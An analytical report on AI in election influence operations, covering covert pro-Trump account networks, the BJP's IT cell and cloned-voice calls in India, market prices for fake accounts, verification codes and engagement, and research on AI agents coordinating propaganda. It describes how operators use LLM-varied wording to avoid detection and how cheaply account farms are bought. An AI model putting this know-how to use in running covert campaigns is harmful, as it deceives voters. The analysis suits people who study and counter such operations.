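In October 2025 Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders predicted that one party would do most of the AI campaigning. In *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections*, published on Schneier on Security, they wrote that it was more likely to be the Republicans, because the White House was already posting AI-generated memes. The evidence on covert accounts is consistent with this prediction. The 686 accounts, the 2025 networks and the TikTok avatars all supported Trump, and neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found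 similar left-leaning networks of avatars.

That doesn't mean Republican organizations ran them. The Republican National Committee said it had no part in the avatars. Spammers may simply have found Trump supporters a more rewarding audience. Operators can also fake an account's politics, as Rally Forge did with its democratic socialist persona. On the Democratic side, the best-documented paid posting came from real people, Bloomberg's organizers and Steyer's creators.

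Russian covert activity drew the most attention in the final weeks. Bond (2026), in *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, reported that Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics from earlier elections. On October 20 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its claims to users, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A domestic party could try the same thing, which would give an operator a new way to reach people without a following on any platform.

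After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still listed AI's reliability and effectiveness among the fundamental questions researchers had to answer. Fewer people may now be looking for covert accounts. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), introducing a December interview with Linvill and Warren in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, noted that the US government may have dismantled much of its capacity to monitor influence operations. The lack of a proven partisan AI network in the midterms is therefore weak evidence that none existed.

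### Easier entry or fewer witnesses

Alethea says the 2025 network it reported on shows that generative AI is "lowering the barrier to sophisticated influence operations". But it didn't identify the operator, so nobody can know whether the operator was unable to run such operations before generative AI. A consultancy that once hired teenagers for this kind of work could have built the network.

Unknown operators have also become more common for a simpler reason, which is that automated networks need fewer people who could expose them. Reporters learned about Rally Forge from four people with knowledge of the effort, including the father of two girls who worked on it. Campaign finance records showed the payments, and the Stanford researchers found websites that the firm's president had registered. Most of this trail existed because the firm employed people and had a client that filed accounts.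 The 686-account network needed few employees, if any, so few workers or relatives could talk to reporters. Its leaks revealed the model and some of the instructions, but not who was paying.

There would be more unsolved cases than before even if established firms ran every AI network, so the increase doesn't show that AI has brought in new operators. Better evidence would be an identified person with no staff, little money and no history in the business, like the person in Bangladesh whom Anthropic caught running an invented news service alone. None of the American networks has been traced to such a person.

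The TikTok avatars come closest, even without names. Their captions suggest that many of the operators were not native English speakers, and such people could hardly have passed on camera as American women before AI video. They could already earn money from American partisans in other ways, though. Graham Brookie, who directed the Digital Forensic Research Lab, recalled in the Post's story about Arizona that Macedonian teenagers were writing salacious articles for money in 2016. AI seems to have let similar entrepreneurs make videos, where their faces and accents used to reveal that they were foreign. The woman whom Trump reposted spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two videos, on January 15, but sounded American by the next day.

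## India's 2024 election

India voted between 19 April and 1 June 2024, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) stayed in power with its allies' help. The parties' best-documented AI spending was on messages in politicians' own names and voices, rather than on invented personas. One likely reason is that the BJP already had a huge number of real people to post for it.

### The BJP's IT cell

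The BJP's information technology (IT) cell runs the party's social media with a small paid core and many volunteers. *How BJP's IT Cell Waged War And Won In UP* (Bhardwaj, 2017) describes how the cell worked during that year's state election in Uttar Pradesh. The state team had 25 members, and about 5,000 more people worked in the regions, districts and constituencies. A separate team of 20 professionals, including designers and cartoonists, made the content. By election day the cell had access to more than 9,000 WhatsApp groups with an average of 150 users each.

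These figures come from party officials, who said that at least 1.35 million people read the cell's messages. That number is 9,000 times 150, so it counts someone who belongs to three groups three times and assumes that everyone reads every message.

Some of this work was covert. A taxi driver who had supported a rival party told Bhardwaj that WhatsApp messages about abducted Hindu girls had changed his mind. He did not know the messages were part of a campaign. One member of the cell admitted anonymously that many messages about opponents were false.

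National figures are less reliable. The National reported that the head of the IT cell, Amit Malviya, claimed about 1.2 million social media volunteers in 2019 but did not explain what they did. ISAS (2019), a Singapore research institute, reported that the party had three WhatsApp groups for each of India's "over 90,000" polling booths. India had about a million booths, so the institute probably dropped a zero, which would make the total around three million groups. By 2024, party leaders were telling Deccan Herald that the cell managed more than five million groups.

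Reporters have been able to check a few of these claims. Before Rajasthan's 2023 state election, a party official said that the BJP had 38,000 groups there with about 1,000 members each, or 38 million memberships in total. For *Lord Ram, Congress-bashing, Kanhaiya Lal* (2023), Newslaundry's reporters joined about a dozen of the groups, which had between 55 and 468 members. That is a small sample, but even if all 38,000 groups were as large as the largest of these, they would have under 18 million memberships.

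The party also paid a firm called ABM for help in 2019. According to HuffPost India, ABM had at least 161 full-time employees in 12 offices and managed the two pages that spent the most on Facebook ads. In its inventory for that year, the Oxford Internet Institute estimated that India had several teams of 50 to 300 people and about $1.4 million in contracts and advertising (Counterview, 2019).

Other parties had similar but smaller operations. In Karnataka's 2018 election, Congress, the main national opposition party, had 30 people in a Bangalore office making videos and memes, according to BOOM. Rest of World (2024) still found no other party with a WhatsApp operation comparable to the BJP's.

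### Few writers to replace

The IT cell employed few people whom an LLM could replace. An internal report from one day of the 2017 campaign listed 12 official posts. The text would have cost about $5 at Musser's average of 44 cents for a human-written post. Five were picture collages, which cost more, but the party had to make each one only once, and volunteers forwarded it to thousands of groups.

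In Rajasthan, the WhatsApp team at state headquarters employed about 10 people, while 2,000 to 2,500 volunteers monitored the groups, according to *Lord Ram, Congress-bashing, Kanhaiya Lal*, The News Minute's republication of the Newslaundry story. The official in charge said that IT cell workers in other districts served "without any charge". Replacing them with software would save the party no wages, as with Serbia's municipal employees, and the party would lose their contacts. In Uttar Pradesh, much of the work was phoning people to persuade them to add a cell member to a group they already belonged to. Members claimed that this worked 30 to 40% of the time.

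Volunteers on Twitter mostly pasted text that organizers had written. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 pro-BJP WhatsApp groups around the 2019 general election and found 75 campaigns to make a hashtag trend on Twitter. Organizers announced a time and linked to a document of ready-made tweets. They wrote 100 tweets for #ModiMeinHaiDum, a slogan praising Modi's strength. Within minutes of the 9 a.m. start, 68 people had posted almost 500 tweets from the list. The hashtag trended for eight hours and gathered 46,000 tweets, although only 416 people had used the ready-made ones.

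The researchers found no evidence that anyone paid the participants. They could not directly verify that the BJP ran the campaigns, but they thought its social media department most likely did, Telangana Today reported. If so, the party needed to write only 100 sentences to get a nationwide trend.

The organizers had asked volunteers to reword the tweets, but many posted them unchanged. This made the campaigns easy to trace, and Jakesch and colleagues were able to match 82,200 tweets to the documents. If an LLM wrote a different tweet for each volunteer, researchers could not trace campaigns this way.

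### Cloned voices and dead leaders

Indian politicians were using AI before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the BJP's Manoj Tiwari appeared in a 44-second video speaking English and Haryanvi, two languages he doesn't speak. Supporters shared it in 5,800 WhatsApp groups without mentioning AI, according to WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024). By 2024 a small industry was selling such videos, along with phone calls that greeted voters by name in a politician's cloned voice. Most of the figures on this industry come from people who work in it.

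| What WIRED reported | Figure | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in cloned voices, in the two months before voting began | Over 50 million | An unnamed messaging operator |
| Calls by the firm iToConnect in two southern states over two weeks | 25 million | Apparently the firm |
| Cost of a call by a person | About 4 rupees, eight times the cost of an AI call | An iToConnect executive |
| Price of a digital avatar | 125,000 rupees ($1,500) | Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a vendor |
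| Price of a voice clone | 60,000 rupees ($720) | Jadoun |
| Size of the market for authorized deepfakes | $60 million | No estimator named |

GNET (2024), a network of researchers on extremism, also reports the 50 million calls and the eightfold saving, but probably did not arrive at these figures independently.

At half a rupee each, 50 million AI calls would have cost about $300,000, compared with $2.4 million for human callers. That would be a saving only if the parties would otherwise have hired people. Ordinary recorded messages were cheaper still, so a campaign that switched from them to cloned voices paid more per call, but each voter heard a politician say his or her name. One provider told WIRED that people stayed on the line longer for the AI calls.

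The $60 million estimate is hard to reconcile with these prices, since the calls would account for only 0.5% of it. Jadoun's firm earned $55,000 from five campaigns, or $11,000 each, and $60 million would pay for more than 5,000 campaigns of that size. The estimate is still possible, because big consultancies charge much more than he does and videos cost more than calls. But it deserves less trust than the number of calls, which at least came from somebody in the business.

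Some campaigns used AI to imitate people who had died. Jadoun made a video in which Y. S. Rajasekhara Reddy, who died in a helicopter crash in 2009, endorsed his son, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh. In Tamil Nadu, a company phoned voters in the voice of the late chief minister J. Jayalalithaa, with her party's permission but not her family's. A Congress candidate, Vijay Vasanth, circulated a video in which his dead father asked people to vote for him. An actor could have imitated any of these voices, though probably not as convincingly or in as many calls.

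Conversational AI was not ready. When Jadoun tried it on real voters, the clone made things up, and in one call it spoke so loudly it seemed to be screaming. The head of Jarvis Consulting, which oversees the BJP's 20,000 call centre operators, wanted AI to take over asking party workers routine questions, such as whether their posters had arrived. He hoped for 100,000 such calls a day, only five per operator, but said the products vendors had shown him fell far short of what the vendors had promised.

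All these messages named the politician they were meant to help, so they were not influence operations, but they often hid the use of AI. After iToConnect's calls in 2023, delighted voters went to party offices believing the candidate had phoned them personally.

Parties and their supporters also made cruder AI content themselves. Jadoun told BOOM that anyone could clone ten voices for less than five dollars, so parties did not need a firm like his for unethical work. VOA (2024) reported on two fake viral videos that showed the film stars Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticizing the government and asking people to vote for Congress. Even so, Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* (2024) judged that the campaigns had mostly used AI constructively.

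### Why creators made AI obvious

The best evidence on why people in this business used AI as they did comes from *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025), which has almost the same title as the DCWeekly study. It is based on 55 interviews with 72 people. The 35 in Taiwan, interviewed around its January 2024 election, were all "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The 37 in India, interviewed in June 2024 just after the vote, also included "creators", such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

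The researchers sorted AI depictions of politicians by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the depiction was flattering.

| | Obvious AI | Hidden AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as Modi's face on a dancing rapper | "Auth fakes", which the politician has authorized, such as a speech dubbed into another language |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as two opposition leaders in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fakes", such as a speech altered to include a controversial remark |

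The interviewees had expected many hidden attacks but saw relatively few. Indian creators often protected themselves by making their use of AI obvious, with a watermark or a cartoonish style. A fake that fools people can lead to a defamation charge, and one influencer said an arrest had made him more careful. Jadoun began adding watermarks after a scandal in late 2023 over a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna. Others feared losing work if clients learned they had done something shady. The creators also thought they lost little by being open. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team made one image more cartoonish so nobody would think it was real, and the message still got through.

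This explanation is convincing for people who work under their own names, but less reliable for the market as a whole. People who make illegal fakes are unlikely to discuss them with researchers from Microsoft, and those who did talk had a business reason to sound responsible. One person, Jadoun, is a source for WIRED, BOOM, VOA and the interview study. The 50 million calls, the most common use for which there is a figure, should also count as hidden use, because many voters had no idea they were hearing a cloned voice. Openness may be more typical of images and memes than of the calls.

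Fear of legal trouble or of losing clients does little to restrain people with disposable accounts. An influencer told Daepp and colleagues that operators of paid hashtag campaigns still paid people to post, because labor is cheap in India, but used ChatGPT to write the captions. ChatGPT's captions were more varied than a hired writer's, so fact-checkers were less likely to notice that the posts were sponsored. The influencer did not say that this made campaigns cheaper. In Taiwan, where the researchers had no creators to interview, defenders described similar floods of reworded posts, including one after a mistranslated official alert about a satellite launch.

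Shrivastav is the clearest example of AI widening the market. His local staff used ChatGPT to translate regional languages into rough English for him, so a consultant from the north could now work anywhere in India. He was already in the business, though, so AI gave him more places to sell his services without making him a new kind of operator.

### STOIC's one-day campaign

STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, was already running a network of fake accounts about the war in Gaza, aimed mainly at Americans and Canadians, when it turned to India in early May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), the firm used the models behind ChatGPT to write English comments that criticized the BJP and praised Congress. Accounts that had been posting about Canada switched to Indian politics. OpenAI disrupted the Indian activity less than 24 hours after it began.

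OpenAI put the whole network in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale and found little if any engagement except from its own accounts. Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts, 11 Pages and 32 Instagram accounts. About 500 accounts followed the Pages and about 2,000 followed the Instagram accounts (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Threat Report*). The network appeared to have bought some of its likes and followers from Vietnam, so its real audience was probably smaller.

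These numbers cover every subject STOIC posted about, and India must have accounted for a small fraction of them. A campaign that lasted less than a day could hardly have built an audience, so its failure is weak evidence of how a longer one would have done in India. The Gaza campaigns ran for months with no more success, and are better evidence that cheap comments were not enough to build an audience. STOIC also had to keep replacing accounts that Meta's automated systems disabled, probably with new ones from account farms, and its use of AI did nothing to reduce that expense.

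OpenAI did not name a client. Business Standard (2024) reported that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a BJP minister, said the case made it obvious that his party was the target of operations "by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties". STOIC's praise for Congress is consistent with his claim but doesn't prove it. The firm was preparing a campaign for Ghana too, so it may have been looking for customers or demonstrating its abilities to an existing one.

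STOIC had much less to fear from Indian law than an Indian influencer does, and it could discard its accounts. This fits the interview study's explanation of who hides their AI use, but the Indian hashtag campaigns show that being abroad isn't necessary.

### The 2025 and 2026 state elections

The clearest change since 2024 is in the law. During the general election, the Election Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them, and the information technology ministry asked platforms to label synthetic content. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that neither instruction had statutory force. By September 2026 India had rules on labelling and rapid takedowns, but still no single law against cloning a person's face or voice, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). An AI video of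 Kerala's chief minister dancing, which had drawn millions of views, prompted the article.

An open campaign loses almost nothing by labelling its AI content, and an anonymous account can ignore the labelling rules until somebody finds its owner. The rules therefore probably push identifiable creators further towards content that is obviously AI-generated but do little about hidden networks.

Complaints about hidden attacks continued. In November 2026, Delhi Police opened a case over a video that, according to the BJP, used AI to put false remarks about China and Pakistan into a speech by its president, Nitin Nabin (IANS, *Delhi Police lodge case over AI-generated video of BJP chief Nitin Nabin*, 2026). Police cases are a poor guide to how common such videos are compared with flattering ones, because people are unlikely to report fakes that make them look good.

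The BJP still relies on experienced organizers. The national social media team it appointed in August 2026 includes Deepak Mhaske, who had run its social media for the 2025 election in Bihar and for two state elections in 2022. Within a day of his appointment, 1,342 of the 6,905 posts on his X account had disappeared, according to Newslaundry's *BJP promises ‘positive content’* (2026). Opponents can search the old posts of a party official who uses his own name, while someone running an invented persona can abandon the account and its history.

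*Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies expect AI videos of top politicians to spread on a much larger scale when seven more states vote in 2027. The warning concerns hostile groups, not the parties' own campaigns, and includes no estimate of numbers or cost.

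## Fake accounts, reach and AI agents

Every covert post requires an account. The BJP could ask volunteers to use their own accounts, and Rally Forge had teenagers who posted under slight variations of their real names. An operator without such people has to make or buy fake accounts, and cheaper writing does not lower that cost.

### The price of an account

Registering a fake account usually requires a phone number that can receive a one-time code. The account also needs a name and a picture, and a few months of harmless posts make it more convincing. To reach anyone, it needs followers or a place to post where people are already reading.

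The codes have a market price because sellers with thousands of SIM cards receive them for customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced a daily index of these sellers' prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. Averaged across countries, a code cost 10 cents for X or Instagram, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

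Buying a verification code does not always produce a working account. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one big seller and over 90% with another. At the 21% rate, a buyer who also pays for failed attempts could spend 48 cents on an account that seems to cost 10.

Some sellers offer finished accounts for even less. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) reports average prices of 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 8.6 on Facebook, from a test for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in late 2025. The Instagram and X prices are lower than the average price of a verification code for those platforms, probably because sellers use the cheapest numbers and spread the cost of each SIM card over many platforms. Accounts this cheap are unlikely to have any history or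 followers.

The table prices 686 accounts, the size of the pro-Trump network that Clemson found in 2024.

| What the operator buys | Price each | 686 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Finished X accounts | €0.013 | €9 |
| Codes for X, average across countries | $0.10 | $69 |
| The same codes, if only 21% work | $0.48 | $327 |
| Codes for WhatsApp, average across countries | $1.02 | $700 |
| Codes in Japan, average across platforms | $4.93 | $3,382 |

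Paying Americans $15 an hour to write that network's 130,000 posts would have cost about $195,000, while running the model cost at most about $3,100. Even at the Japanese price, the accounts would have cost only about as much as the highest estimate for running the model. Musser's warning that accounts often cost more than content must therefore refer to the work of setting accounts up, replacing them and giving them an audience, rather than to the registration fee.

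### What suspensions cost

Choosing a name and pictures for an account might take ten minutes. At $4 an hour, that costs 67 cents, several times the price of the code. An operator pays this again whenever a platform suspends an account, so the yearly cost depends on how often that happens.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own posts and identified the 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, X had removed 82% of these accounts, Facebook 39%, Instagram 22% and TikTok 4%. The average across seven platforms was 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. The Russian network VKontakte raised that average by removing 96%, while the five big Western platforms averaged 40%.

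The next table shows what it would cost to keep 500 accounts running for a year if codes cost 10 cents each and setup costs 67 cents.

| Share removed every five weeks | Accounts needed in a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (TikTok in 2025) | 708 | $543 |
| 13% (average of all platforms tested in 2024) | 1,176 | $902 |
| 82% (X in 2025) | 4,764 | $3,652 |

If these accounts posted the 650,000 messages of the earlier worked example, each would post three or four times a day. Human writers would cost $260,000, and an LLM with a reviewer about $70,000. Even at X's removal rate, the accounts would add only about 5% to the cost of the reviewed campaign. But if nobody reviewed the drafts, the text would cost less than $400, and the accounts would cost about nine times as much. Musser's warning therefore applies best to operators who have automated the writing completely.

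Weaker enforcement makes this work cheaper even without AI. If X's removal rate fell from its 2025 level to the 2024 average, the operator would save $2,750 a year, about seven times the cost of the unreviewed text. Operators who spent months building their accounts would save more, because they lose an account's followers as well as its registration when it is suspended.

Platforms have often enforced their rules loosely. In NATO StratCom COE's first test, in 2019, more than 95% of the fake accounts its researchers reported were still online three weeks later. Arab News' *‘Sleeper agent’ bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says* describes a network of nearly 1,200 accounts that had produced over 100 million posts, or more than 80,000 each on average. Some had escaped detection for as long as 15 years. The Press Herald reported that Stanford researchers found 86 accounts still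 active on X after Meta had exposed the networks behind them.

In the 2025 results, removals rose and X did better than any other Western platform, which complicates the idea that enforcement has simply got weaker. But NATO's researchers were testing crude bots that sell likes in bulk, and political networks on X have found it easier to avoid removal. Apparently all 686 accounts were still up after eight months, and the Rwandan accounts stayed up after Clemson named them.

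In November 2025, X also began showing where accounts are based, a measure that removes no accounts or posts. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) compares about five million posts from the seven weeks before the change and the fourteen weeks after it, and finds that accounts with a false location became less active. This raises costs for foreign operators, although the Cambridge team notes that many sellers offer ways around such labels. It has little effect on a ruling party's trolls, who live in the country they claim to live in.

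### Paying for reach

Fake engagement is cheap as well. In 2019, €300 bought 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers, according to Gizmodo. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views for a reported €252. The 2025 price is uncertain because their report also gives €252 as the total for a separate test with advertisements, whose two parts cost €251 together.

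In that second test, €121 bought 17,442 comments, or 0.7 cents each. Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought 200 comments, or 5 cents each. LLMs may have helped lower the price, but the two tests covered different posts, and delivery in the second was erratic, with Instagram posts receiving more than three times the comments ordered and TikTok posts receiving none. An operator who wants only a high comment count can buy comments for far less than the 12 cents each it costs to draft and review them with an LLM.

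Advertisements can bring readers, unlike bought comments. The other €130 went on ads placed through purchased accounts. These ads received 206,234 views, at 63 cents per thousand. At that price, the 4.5 million views that the 686 accounts got from their replies would have cost about €2,800. But the ads drew only 200 likes, and they were not political, so a political campaign might face stricter checks. Posts by people whom readers trust cost much more. One post by a Philippine influencer costs $190 to $300, as much as 1,900 to 3,000 codes for X.

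Most of the demand for fake accounts is commercial. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 495 million posts by coordinated accounts on Japanese-language X and estimates that about 188,000 of them (0.038%) were political claims. Most of the rest were requests for money or meaningless repeated strings. Political clients therefore buy from an industry that spammers and scammers already support, which helps keep prices low.

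Elections seem to raise the price of some verification codes. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the Cambridge team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp show users' phone numbers, so an outsider needs a local number to pass as a local. The increase is a plausible sign of political demand, but it is hardly an obstacle, since it adds only 15 cents to the price of a WhatsApp code.

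The sellers' income also seems small compared with what political consultants charge. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues traced about $265,000 in payments to one seller over 26 months, less than half the value of the 30 million pesos that some Philippine strategists said they received for a three-month campaign. Sellers use many payment addresses, so the seller's actual income is probably higher.

### Fewer posts, more pictures

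If the cost of writing had been holding operators back, they should now be posting more. The best evidence comes from *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, in which Two Six Technologies, a US national-security contractor, compares pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Two Six combined analysts' judgement with machine-learning models. The models looked for accounts that shared pro-Russian or pro-Chinese content without admitting a tie to either government, and that either posted automatically or posed as someone else. On average, 86% of the accounts the models flagged fit this description, and the models found 83% of the accounts that did.

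These accounts posted half as much in 2026 as in 2024, and more slowly. More of the pro-Russian ones went silent for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two. Two Six concludes that operators are probably using AI to make pictures and translate rather than to post more, but it infers this from the posts and has not seen the operators' prompts.

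The number of active accounts stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 on each side. Two Six calls this no major increase, but the range is wide. If the number had risen from 5,000 to 11,000 while each account halved its posts, total posts would not have fallen.

The study also leaves out "burner" accounts, which exist to push a single story. It would therefore miss accounts like the bulk-created ones in the Russian campaign that Alethea described in October 2026. Some operators may have moved their bulk work to disposable accounts and kept the older ones for careful posting. The EU's diplomatic service found AI-generated material in 27% of the incidents it analysed for 2025 and concluded that Russia and China now produce content faster with fewer resources, according to UNITED24 Media. Its figures don't contradict Two Six's because they measure how many incidents involved AI, not how much each operator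 posted.

The typical account in the study received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts, so it lost almost no reactions by halving its output. But each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post. One of their posts drew as many reactions as roughly 50 to 1,100 posts from a typical account. These accounts also wrote much of the material that the others repeated. In 2026, 72% of their posts contained original content, compared with 10% across the whole group.

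Each post also risks getting the account suspended. The expected cost is the price of replacing the account multiplied by the chance of suspension. A throwaway account costs about 77 cents to replace, so a one-in-a-thousand risk adds less than a tenth of a cent to each post. A persona that took 100 hours to build at $4 an hour is worth $400, so the same risk adds 40 cents, as much as the $4-an-hour writer in the earlier example cost per post. Free text therefore gives an operator with such accounts little reason to post more.

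Two Six's findings may not apply to party trolls. Its method excludes accounts that post only about another country's politics without mentioning China, Russia or Ukraine, and it did not study domestic networks. A client who judges a firm by how many comments it posts, like the imaginary candidate in the Ghana example, will still pay for volume.

### Agents that run accounts

A person who drafts posts with an LLM still has to log in, choose which posts to answer and keep each character consistent. An AI agent is a program in which an LLM takes such actions itself, so it could also save the wages paid for this work.

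AI agents could run fake accounts for much less than human trolls cost. Under Venezuela's leaked plan, one person managed 23 accounts, so 500 accounts would need 22 people. At $4 an hour for 160 hours a month, their wages would total about $169,000 a year. Suppose instead that an agent visits each account once a day and uses 22,000 tokens per visit, mostly for reading. At 50 cents per million tokens, the output price of OpenAI's cheapest model in late 2026, the computing would cost about $2,000 a year. The token count is a guess, but 20 times as many tokens would cost about $40,000, still less than a quarter of the wages. A full-time supervisor would add $7,700. A party whose trolls are already on the public payroll would save much less.

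Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that used GPT-4o and image tools to create posts and publish them on all seven platforms, with no human involvement after setup. The system followed a fixed sequence and did not decide whom to answer. The 686 accounts in Clemson's study replied to strangers, apparently without supervision, but never responded when somebody answered them.

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, tested whether agents could also coordinate. The researchers, from the University of Southern California and partner universities, built a simulated social network with 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign. In one version, the ten operators knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their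 teammates were. In the last, they met every five rounds to propose strategies, and a separate agent combined the proposals into a plan. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

Operators who knew their teammates were nearly as effective as those who planned together. The share of operators' reposts that went to each other's posts was 82% when they knew only the goal, 96% when they knew the team, and 94% when they planned together. Ordinary agents reposted each operator post an average of 0.75, 1.02 and 1.19 times in those three versions, respectively. The number of comments barely changed, and the operators did not reach a more varied audience.

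These results are better evidence about coordination than about persuasion. The ordinary users were language models too, so their reposts are weak evidence of whether people would respond, and the operators did not have to deal with suspended accounts. Turkey's retweet rings had already reposted teammates' messages without AI, but the agents removed the need for a person to organize the reposting.

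The operators were also conspicuous because their posts were so similar. On a measure where identical meaning scores 1, their posts averaged 0.89 to 0.91, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for ordinary agents. Telling operators about their teammates made them more alike, which could help a platform detect them. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents, and quotes Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, saying that such campaigns are "already technically possible". The simulation supports that claim for coordination, but building accounts that survive and attract real followers is a separate problem.

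Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious forecast in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a warning that *Science* published in 2026. The 22 researchers, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their wording, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect swarms to test messages constantly and settle into communities for long periods. They say the harms would depend on how platforms and governments act.

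Schroeder and colleagues' main example of the limits of human labor is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could make such work cheaper and faster. But more posts alone would not widen the audience of a campaign that keeps reaching the same small group. A swarm of AI agents would have to be better at finding new people, which its ability to adapt is supposed to make possible.

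None of the American networks described earlier meets the full definition. The accounts Clemson studied had lasting names but showed no sign of memory, and those in Alethea's 2025 report contradicted themselves about Trump. Two Six found that Russian and Chinese operators were not widely using agents to create accounts, possibly because they lacked the skill or because X's defences were good enough. Schroeder and colleagues also want governments to disrupt the market in fake engagement and to apply the rules to parties, campaigns and their contractors. That would raise operators' costs whether or not they use agents.

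### What GoLaxy built

Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that grew out of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, come closest to describing a working system of this kind. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Vanderbilt University researchers Brett J. Goldstein and Brett V. Benson found the 399 pages, which the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab later analysed. The pages describe a product called the GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System. According to TaiwanPlus, Doublethink Lab says GoLaxy built an AI system that can follow political trends, choose targets and spread content through fake accounts.

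GoLaxy's reported campaigns are less advanced than its product. In 2020, the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong to counter opposition to the new National Security Law, according to the AI Incident Database (2025). In 2022 and 2023, it allegedly used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's Zero Covid policy. Before Taiwan's January 2024 election, it reportedly recommended messages that would weaken the governing Democratic Progressive Party. The Hong Kong work was mostly surveillance, the Zero Covid campaign was conventional amplification that began before ChatGPT's release, and the Taiwan work was advice.

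Other accounts of the documents go further. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) says that GoLaxy had run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and collected data on members of the US Congress. Vanderbilt University (2025) more cautiously says that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" AI-driven campaigns in both places. The Record describes personas made for a single target, which the documents suggest were already in use in Hong Kong and Taiwan and possibly in the United States.

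The safest reading is that GoLaxy had a system for collecting data and at least some ability to run fake accounts, but that its use of individually tailored AI personas on real voters is unproven. A company has good reason to overstate what its product can do in its own papers, and outside researchers have trouble measuring the product's effect.

The papers also don't establish how much such a system saves. The German Marshall Fund (2026) reports, without endorsing, an allegation by X's head of product that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts on the platform. Verification codes for that many accounts would cost $0.5 million to $1 million at the average price for X, a small sum for a government. Only a state or a large party could afford to keep that many accounts convincingly active by hand, so agents would matter most for operators at that scale.

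### A research center with real employees

A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used AI very differently. Its operators ran a self-described research platform, the Social Research Center, through an invented person named "Mia Clark", and hired people in Latin America to work for it. OpenAI calls the case "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

The center's employees apparently believed they were doing honest research. Much of what it published seems to have been their own work rather than AI-generated (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the activity seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

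Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. They did use it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted at least some of the resulting stories. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. Most of its earlier partisan cases had reached Category 2.

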